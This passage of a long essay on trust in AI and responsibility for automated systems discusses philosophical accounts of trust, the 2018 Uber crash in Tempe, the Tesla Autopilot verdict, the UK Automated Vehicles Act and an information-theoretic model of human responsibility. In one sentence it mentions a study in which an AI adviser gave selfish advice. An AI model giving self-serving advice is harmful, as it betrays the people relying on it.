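*Should we Trust Social Robots?* concludes that for now we should not trust social robots, because they may do harm that nobody is clearly responsible for putting right. If Coeckelbergh is right that much of our trust isn't chosen, Helen can't easily follow this advice, but the designers and the clinic can because they choose the voice.

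### Trust that passes through a machine

In 2010, Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes examined whether technology could be trustworthy in any sense beyond being reliable. The most promising candidates were intelligent systems that interact with users and large systems made up of both people and machines, but accounts of trust that attribute motives to the trusted party did not straightforwardly fit either. They concluded that any workable idea of trustworthy technology would have to be very different from the one we apply to people. Nickel went on to develop such an idea.

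In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel starts from the fact that most people never meet the engineers they depend on. A driver who relies on a bridge presumes that engineers designed it with care, so she trusts them indirectly. He distinguishes this trust from strategic reliance, in which we use something without thinking that anyone ought to take our reliance into account. He argues that we should take talk of trust in automation seriously, partly because engineers have introduced automation into areas such as medicine, where inviting people to trust it has ethical consequences.

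Durán and Pozzi describe Nickel's 2022 account of trust. A doctor trusts a program when she gives it discretion (limited authority to settle some question) and expects both that it will work as intended and that it ought to. The obligation is about the program, but its designers and developers have to meet it.

Baier's account already included discretion. She noted that the people we trust usually have some choice, within limits, over how to look after what we leave with them. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents trusted him to do, even if he meant well.

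The same idea helps to assign responsibility in Helen's case. Dr Shah let the program settle whether she needed further tests. If its makers had built it only to put urgent cases at the front of a queue, he gave it more authority than it was designed for, and the mistake is mainly his. If they sold it to decide who needed further tests, but had tested it only on pale skin and Helen's skin is dark, they failed in their obligation, and he may have had no way of knowing about the flaw. If they tested it properly and said how often it misses a melanoma, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, as with the false alarm at Grace's clinic.

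Durán and Pozzi object that on this account Dr Shah may really be trusting the designers. Fossa (2019) accepts this conclusion in *«I Don't trust you, you faker!»*. He argues that users only rely on an artificial agent, but that it indirectly mediates trust between them and the people who design, make, sell and deploy it. Margit Sutrop likewise held that talk of trust in AI is really about trust in people and institutions.

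Durán and Pozzi reply to Sutrop that developers can't always foresee what a learning system will do. Matthias made the same point about lifts and Mars vehicles. This doesn't seem to defeat Sutrop's view, because Helen can trust a company to test its program carefully, publish the program's failures and withdraw it when doctors report a problem, without expecting the company to predict each error.

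Jeff Buechner and Tavani had tried to include machines among the things we can trust by arguing that we can trust a whole network of people and software, such as the one behind an auction on eBay. They compared this to a passenger who gets poor service on a flight and resents the airline rather than any one employee. Ryan replies that if the passenger resents the airline and not its individual staff, then an eBay user likewise trusts the company, and this gives no reason to think the user also trusts its software.

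*Trust in technology* argues that experts can pass well-founded trust in a technology on to lay people. If Dr Shah had told Helen that independent researchers had tested the program on patients like her and that it missed one melanoma in fifty, she would have had a good reason to trust the result or to insist on a biopsy. But her reason would have been only as good as his, and she would have had no way to tell if his figures came from the company's brochure.

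### Facts, words and who should answer

These accounts describe Helen's visit in different ways:

| View | Who trusts what |
|---|---|
| Ryan and Al | Helen trusts Dr Shah, and he may trust the company, but he only relies on the program |
| Nguyen | Dr Shah also trusts the program, if he has stopped questioning it |
| Coeckelbergh | Helen trusts the clinic and whatever it uses, without having decided to |
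| Nickel | Dr Shah trusts the program to settle a question, and its designers must ensure that it can |
| Fossa | The program carries trust between its users and the people behind it |

They disagree very little about the facts of the program. None of them depends on the program having feelings or being able to answer for its mistakes. Some other philosophers attribute a weak form of agency to AI. Georg Starke and colleagues compare AI to the "Berlin key", which a resident can't take out of the lock until she has locked the door. They reason that if a key can be an agent in this sense, so can an AI system. They may be right, but something can have this kind of agency without being able to answer for its mistakes, so it doesn't help Helen.

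The factual disagreements are mostly about people, such as whether patients feel towards a talking robot what they feel towards a nurse, and whether doctors stop questioning a program after a hundred correct results. Researchers can study both questions without first agreeing on what "trust" means. If Ryan and Nguyen each replaced the word with what they meant by it, such as "relied on it without questioning it" or "expected it to be moved by her need", much of their dispute would disappear.

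Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would not remove every difficulty. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, defend the term "trustworthy AI" because they think the usual accounts miss the moral side of how people design and use these systems. A case discussed by Durán and Pozzi might illustrate this concern. Researchers reported that a neural network could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. Even if that figure were correct, a judge who jailed people because of their facial features would be acting unjustly. The network might well be "reliable", the word Ryan prefers, but that would not make it fit for a court. Ryan can reply that the judge is at fault, not the network, and both sides could still agree on what the court should do.

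They also nearly agree on who should answer to Helen. Ryan and Al name the people who develop AI and those who use it. Nickel puts the obligation on the designers, and Sutrop's view implies much the same. None of them would have Helen seek an explanation from the program itself. How to divide the duty between Dr Shah, the clinic that bought the program and the company that sold it depends on what each of them did, so a theory of trust alone can't settle it.

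### Does the word divert responsibility?

Ryan's most practical objection is that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. He draws on Joanna Bryson, who predicted in 2018 that malicious developers would try to escape liability by blaming their systems' autonomy or consciousness. Freiman likewise warns in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) that people may assign responsibility to systems that can't bear it.

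Part of this objection is logical. If "trustworthy" means, among other things, "open to blame", then anyone who calls Dr Shah's program trustworthy falsely implies that it can be blamed. But it doesn't follow that the company gets less blame, because one party can gain responsibility without another losing any. A hospital can call its nurses trustworthy and still have to answer for their mistakes. Whether the word diverts responsibility depends on what people do when they hear it, which is an empirical question. Ryan argues that it does but offers no data.

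His main example doesn't provide any either. He reports that makers of self-driving vehicles were acknowledging responsibility for them, and adds that the companies would probably pass it to the software if they could. That guess about their incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show what effect the word "trustworthy" has.

Nickel gives some historical evidence about whom people blame when technology fails. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, people largely blamed the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and lost confidence in engineers generally. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal and the collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, much of the distrust fell on companies and government bodies. Nickel thinks this is partly because governments and large firms had taken over responsibility for technological risks. In these cases, blame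 shifted from a profession to organisations, but people didn't blame the technology itself. They might, however, blame a program that seems to make decisions.

Experiments suggest that people assign responsibility to machines, as observers did to an AI adviser in the 2025 study of selfish advice. Matschak and colleagues' results come closest to supporting Ryan's claim, because trust in the system and the responsibility attributed to it rose together. But neither result shows whether people excused the makers, and neither study compared "trustworthy" with another word.

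Researchers could test Ryan's claim directly and cheaply by giving people the same account of Helen's misdiagnosis, describing the program as "trustworthy AI" to half of them and "reliable AI" to the other half, and asking how much compensation the company, the clinic and Dr Shah should each pay. If Ryan is right, the "trustworthy AI" group should ask for less. They might ask for more, though, because a company that advertises its program as trustworthy has made something like a promise, and on Katherine Hawley's account that gives people a reason to feel let down by the company when the program fails.

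Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt worry that talk of trust in AI will lead patients to value accuracy alone and to trust their doctors less, since a doctor can't always match a program's accuracy. Researchers could test this prediction, for example by comparing patients' trust in their doctors before and after a clinic adopts such a program.

Even a clear result from a questionnaire would have limits, because respondents have nothing to lose by their answers. Since 2018, several fatal crashes involving automated cars have forced prosecutors, courts and companies to decide who faces charges and who pays.

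## 2018 onwards: road crashes and who was held responsible

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it, was in the driver's seat looking away from the road. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In 2025, by contrast, a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal Tesla crash between the driver and the carmaker.

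### The last six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. It was dark, but street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down |
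| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
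| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when she took over | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had detected Herzberg in good time but never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that "other" objects would stay still. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators for such crossings.

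Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. If it couldn't, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though braking hard might have saved someone's life by making the impact slower.

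The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

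### The operator and the company

With these functions disabled or delayed, Uber relied on Vasquez to brake. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and on an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no input from her at that time. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said that she was reading a staff messaging program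 on a work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, she was looking away from the road to read Uber's own messages.

The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". A camera had recorded where she looked, so investigators did not have to infer complacency from the accident itself, a practice critics object to. The recording proves that she monitored the car too little, but not why. She had taken out her phone and put it in the console before leaving the garage, so she may have already decided that the car didn't need watching, or she may have expected to be bored.

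She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which probably encouraged her to trust it. But 73 trips are weak evidence of safety. If the system failed dangerously on one trip in 25, she would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 73 without such a failure.

Uber also had reasons to expect that operators would be inattentive. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in Uber's garage that had the words "It Can Wait" and showed a driver looking at a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

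About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting two people in each car. One had watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made the notes easier to enter, and using one operator per car let Uber run more cars. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice that she was watching television.

Uber had no dedicated safety manager at the time of the crash. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had hired one, put two people back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Its engineers had also moved their radars to another frequency, which resolved a conflict with Volvo's emergency braking and let the braking stay on. Since the conflict could be solved, Uber had reason to delay testing until it was fixed instead of testing without that protection.

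The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine. The board does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

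### Who faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in a neighbouring county, to decide whether to bring charges. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her letter gave no reasons, and she sent it eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She returned the case to the local office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could or should have seen.

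In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. On 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023) she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because it had removed the second employee. According to LAist, the prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Watching the road was not quite her only job, because Uber had also given her the second employee's task of entering notes, but she was not entering any when the car hit Herzberg.

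Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. The settlement meant that no jury had to decide how much of the fault was Uber's.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even though she had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks that news coverage and the way a system is organised can produce this effect without anyone intending it.

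One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators wrongly concluded from a related reading that there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe got less attention.

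In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose and stalled it. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped once the stall became extreme, and it came back only when the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right response. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already started replacing that type of sensor, but news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

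Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could detect this only when patients complained of pain. Inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer's software by the time the accidents became widely known. Elish suggests that operators are more at risk of blame when an accident attracts publicity before anyone has investigated it. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the operator.

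Vasquez's case fits the idea less well than the others do. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas she had a clear view, working brakes, three weeks of training and a rule against using her phone. People are bad at monitoring a reliable machine alone at night, as Bainbridge had warned in her account of the ironies of automation. That would be a good excuse for someone whose mind had wandered for five seconds, but Vasquez spent a third of the drive looking down while her phone played a television show, which makes the excuse much weaker.

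But Elish also warns that blaming the operator can hide the role of other people who had as much control or more, which fits Tempe well. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by looking up a few seconds earlier, and Uber could probably have prevented it by leaving Volvo's braking system on. Uber's managers had months to consider that decision and didn't have to make it during a boring night shift. Vasquez deserved some blame, but that was no reason to blame Uber less. Yet she was the only party convicted in the criminal case.

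Convicting a company is often harder than convicting a driver, because prosecutors usually have to connect the offence to particular people's conduct and state of mind. This difficulty may explain Polk's decision, although she didn't give it as a reason in her letter. It also makes the lack of charges against Uber poor evidence that the company behaved acceptably.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee had to supervise it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

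McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. According to press reports of the 2025 trial, McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to warn him and brake for anything ahead. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" encouraged this mistake, and that other carmakers used more modest names such as "driver assist". They also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for.

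Tesla replied that it told drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla's lawyer pointed out that McGee had driven through the same intersection dozens of times without crashing, and argued that the dropped phone had therefore caused this crash.

That last argument is weak, because a phone on the floor is dangerous only if the driver stops watching the road to find it. If McGee believed the car would stop by itself, his trust helps explain why he took the risk. His earlier trips through the intersection could have strengthened that belief, as Vasquez's 73 trips may have done for her. Tesla's point about the accelerator is stronger, because a driver who presses it should expect the car to keep going unless he believes it will brake anyway in an emergency.

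McGee's testimony may not be reliable, since a driver who has killed someone has an obvious reason to say that the car misled him. If it was accurate, a better name or a clearer warning might have corrected his mistake. Ruth, by contrast, knew about her car's faults and looked at her phone anyway, so she would have needed something that made it harder to look away, such as a camera that checked where she was looking.

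In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette Law School, 2025). The jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot helped enable drivers' inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The verdict doesn't show how much the name "Autopilot" influenced them.

The article *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the award against Tesla as $242,570,000. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent at fault for the crash, so Tesla owed $42.57 million of the $129 million in compensation. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and brought Tesla's total to nearly twice the $129 million.

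Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. At the end of August 2025, Tesla filed a motion asking the judge to overrule the jury, order a new trial or change the award. It argued that it should not be liable for what a distracted driver did and that the punitive damages violated Florida law. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Carrier Management, which expected the company to appeal.

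An appeal court could still reduce or overturn the award, and one jury's division of fault does not bind other juries. The companies in most such cases never face a jury. Fortune notes that judges had dismissed many similar claims against Tesla and the company had settled others before trial. Drivers can still face prosecution. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter.

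Tesla's outcome was so different from Uber's partly because the legal questions were different. A prosecutor decides whether there is enough evidence to charge a person or company with a crime, and does not have to compare that party's fault with anyone else's. The Florida jurors had to divide all the fault between McGee and Tesla, so they had to consider Tesla's share even though they thought McGee's was larger.

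### How people divide the blame

Psychologists have tested whether people tend to blame the human in such cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) used stories about fatal crashes in which a main driver shared control of a car with a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, by intervening and killing a pedestrian the main driver would have avoided. In others, both made mistakes, because the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.

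When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in the Tempe crash, where Uber's system failed to avoid Herzberg and Vasquez failed to take over. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

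The verdict against Tesla partly matches these results, because the jury assigned the human twice as much fault as the company. But the $200 million in punitive damages was not lenient. The jurors had heard evidence about Tesla's design decisions and could make the company pay, while people reading a short story about a crash may think of "the car" as a machine without considering the people who made it. A single verdict can't show which of these differences mattered, but it suggests that results from short stories may not predict jury decisions.

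Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing the idea of the moral crumple zone. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, they asked whether people take into account that automation reduces a driver's ability to take over. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. Explaining the driver's difficulties to a jury may therefore not be enough to shift the blame.

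However, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers overall, although they took the difficulty of the situation into account for both. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because either a machine or a person was driving in each case. A machine seems to get less blame when a person present should have stopped it. Putting a supervisor in the car may therefore reduce the blame a company's technology gets, even if the supervisor does little to improve safety.

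### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK has tried to settle part of this problem before such cars are common. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that arise from how it drives.

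Suppose Ruth buys an authorised car in a few years' time. If it runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator would investigate the company, which could be fined or lose its authorisation. The company would also commit a crime if it gave the regulator false safety information or withheld information it had to provide, with heavier penalties if this led to a death or serious injury. Ruth would remain responsible for things like insurance and making sure passengers wear seat belts. If the car injured someone, the insurer would pay them first under an earlier Act, from 2018, and could then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the injured person would not have to wait for the company and Ruth to settle who was at fault.

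The car may ask Ruth to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. She loses her immunity if she has not taken control by the end of the time allowed. She could then become a moral crumple zone again if the demand came as late as the alert in Tempe, which sounded a fifth of a second before impact. The Act therefore requires authorised cars to give the user enough time to prepare to take control. How well this protects her will depend on whether the times the regulator accepts are long enough for someone who has been reading for an hour.

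The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it or the road so that they can intervene immediately. Both had that duty, so they would have counted as ordinary drivers. The same is true of Ruth in her present car. The Act's advertising rules are more relevant to McGee's case, because they make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring. The government can also reserve particular terms for authorised cars.

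The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations before it can take effect. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, and brought forward small trials of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. On that timetable, private motorists would not get the immunity until late 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the Act will provide no rule for dividing responsibility when a driver and a system she should have been supervising both fail. The Florida jury had to divide responsibility in such a case without a formula.

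## 2018 onwards: measuring a person's share of responsibility

The Florida jurors had to settle on 67 and 33 per cent by discussion. The year before the crash, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) had proposed a way to calculate a person's share. The model, by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measures only a person's causal responsibility for what she and an automatic system do together, averaged over many decisions. They meant it mainly for comparing designs and policies, so the jury could not have used it to determine who caused the crash.

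### Entropy and the share

Suppose Maya inspects parts in a factory. A classification system shows a red light for parts it classifies as defective and a green light for the rest, and Maya then accepts or rejects each part. Imagine someone who knows everything the system measured and how it classified each part, and who tries to predict whether Maya will accept it. If he is always right, Maya has added nothing of her own. Any uncertainty he still has must come from her.

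Douer and Meyer measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

When Maya rejects half the parts in no predictable order, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. It falls to 0.29 bits when she accepts 95 per cent of them, because anyone who guesses "accepted" will usually be right, and to zero when she accepts them all.

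Her share of causal responsibility is

share = H(Z | automation) ÷ H(Z)

Here *Z* is the final outcome, accepted or rejected. H(Z) is the uncertainty about *Z* for someone who knows nothing about the system's work. H(Z | automation) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the system measured, how it analysed those measurements and what it chose.

Suppose the light is red for half the parts, and Maya goes against it 5 per cent of the time, whichever colour it is. She then rejects half the parts overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the colour of the light, the remaining uncertainty is

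−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29 bits

Her share is therefore 0.29. The same calculation for other habits gives these results:

| How often Maya goes against the light | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 per cent of the time | 0.08 |
| 5 per cent | 0.29 |
| 20 per cent | 0.72 |
| 50 per cent | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

Maya's share is larger than the percentage of decisions she changes, because even occasional departures from the light's recommendation make every outcome a little uncertain. The bottom two rows show odder results. If she ignores the light and tosses a coin, she gets the full share, because the light no longer helps to predict the outcome. If she always does the opposite of what the light recommends, her share is zero, because the light still predicts every outcome. The formula measures how unpredictable her choices are, which is a fair guide to her contribution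 only when she uses the system sensibly.

### When the system outperforms the person

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that detects and classifies possible targets. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the system is, has her own evidence, and can overrule it in either direction.

They described the ability of both by detection sensitivity, which is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for something else. At a sensitivity of zero, the readings do not help to tell the two apart. A system that makes both kinds of error equally often classifies 69 per cent of cases correctly at a sensitivity of 1, and 87 per cent at 2.3.

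In their calculations, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. Although she always has the final word, a rational operator seldom overrules a much better system, because she does so only when her own evidence is very strong. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor system gives her little useful information.

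The operator's share of responsibility also depends on whether she and the designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose she thinks hitting a civilian vehicle is far worse than they did, and demands much stronger evidence before firing. She then has good reason to overrule the system, which is accurate but too willing to fire. Her share can rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, even if the system is three times as sensitive as she is.

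The model assigns the operator the same share of responsibility whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. This seems wrong for Patriot, whose two modes differed in this way. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time. If the operator runs out of time, the weapon doesn't fire in the first mode but does in the second, so the result applies only to operators who have time to decide.

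### Users who interfered too much

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the experiment, 60 students did a job like Maya's. Each part appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective parts tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of intact parts. For half the students the overlap was large, which limited their sensitivity to 1, while the others had a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with both a less accurate system, with a sensitivity of 1, and a more accurate one, with a sensitivity of 2.3.

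| Student | System | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students' shares of responsibility rose and fell much as the model predicted, except when a less accurate student had the more accurate system. These students should nearly always have followed the light. They overruled it so often that their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, below the 2.3 that the system achieved alone.

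*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) describes a second experiment with the same result. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs, with one student, the actor, inspecting the parts while the other, the observer, sat behind and watched. Every actor had a sensitivity of 1 and judged 100 parts with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice. Actors gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound part and lost two for accepting a defective one.

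Their average share was 81 per cent with the less accurate system, when 69 would have been best, and 49 per cent with the more accurate one, when 12 would have been best. The average error rates imply that actors overruled the more accurate system on about 15 parts in every 100. They corrected four or five of its mistakes but added about ten of their own, so they got 81 parts right when the system alone would have got 87.

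Actors rated the better system's ability well above their own. Douer and Meyer suggest that people who sense they contribute little may interfere more than they should to feel involved. The experiment didn't test this motive, and the actors may have overestimated their own judgement.

Skitka's students had made the opposite mistake of following their aid too readily, but they had other tasks to do. Douer and Meyer's actors had only one task and could hardly avoid seeing the rectangle. Defects were also common, affecting 40 per cent of parts. Douer and Meyer expect people to rely on the system more, and have a smaller share of the responsibility, when defects are rare, as they are in most real inspection work.

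### How observers judged the actors

After using each system, actors and observers answered questions about how much the actor had contributed to the decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were:

| | Less accurate system | More accurate system | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Observers | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Both groups saw that the actor contributed less when the system was better, but the observers' ratings fell by only about half as much. Douer and Meyer conclude that the observers gave too little weight to what the system could do. They compare this to an error well known in social psychology, in which people attribute someone's behaviour to character and overlook the situation.

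The scale has no correct answers, but the ratings can be roughly compared with the actors' real share by treating 1 as 0 per cent and 7 as 100 per cent. On that basis, the actors' ratings fell by 33 percentage points, close to the 32-point fall in their real share, while the observers' ratings fell by 18. The observers' rating for the better system was 35 per cent, below the actors' real share of 49 per cent. So the observers underestimated the difference between the systems, but they did not clearly overestimate what the actors had done.

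Actors also showed a bias, rating the less accurate system as worse than themselves although the experimenters had made the two equally good. They may have remembered the system's mistakes better than their own.

Observers in the experiment watched every decision, while a manager usually sees only the result. Douer and Meyer report that managers in the factory control room studied in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) considered operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. People can even hold someone responsible who has no control. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people held the occupant of a driverless car more responsible for an accident than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Neither could control the vehicle, so both have a share of zero by Douer and Meyer's measure. An operator might therefore become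 a moral crumple zone even if an engineer could prove that the operator's share was low.

### The feeling of being in control

The "sense of agency" is the feeling that we control our actions and, through them, what happens. Psychologists measure it indirectly using intentional binding, in which the time between an action and its effect seems shorter when people act deliberately than when the same movement is involuntary.

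Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, monitored a flight and changed course when another aircraft was in the way. At the lowest of four levels of automation, they chose the new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the system chose the heading. At the third, it also set the wheel, so people only pressed the button, and at the highest they only watched.

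A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, and participants estimated the delay. The more the system did, the less people felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. They also judged the delay to be longer, but only when it was 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. At the highest level of automation, participants timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of their own button press, so that level is not quite comparable with the others. But their sense of agency also fell across the other three levels, where they always pressed the same button. Approving a machine's decision apparently feels less like acting than making the decision yourself does.

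Thirteen people is a small sample, though each experienced all four levels. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes similar results from other experiments, in which people felt less agency when they had fewer options. It also describes a study in which people who gave coercive orders and people who obeyed them both felt less agency than when they acted freely. If delegating to a machine works like giving orders, the person who delegates may feel less responsible too.

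In an experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), however, people felt no less responsible or guilty when they decided how to divide money jointly with a machine than with another person. This doesn't contradict the flight simulator result, because Kirchkamp and Strobel varied whether the partner was a person or a machine, while Berberian and colleagues varied how much the machine did.

Designers might want operators to feel more in control so that they take more care, but they can create that feeling without giving operators any more control. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, people felt more agency over an automated object when it responded to their actions in a way irrelevant to the task. An operator whose screen flashes at every key press might therefore feel responsible for a process she can't influence. The flashing wouldn't change her share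 of responsibility in Douer and Meyer's formula, which is one advantage of measuring that share from outcomes.

### Judging a single decision

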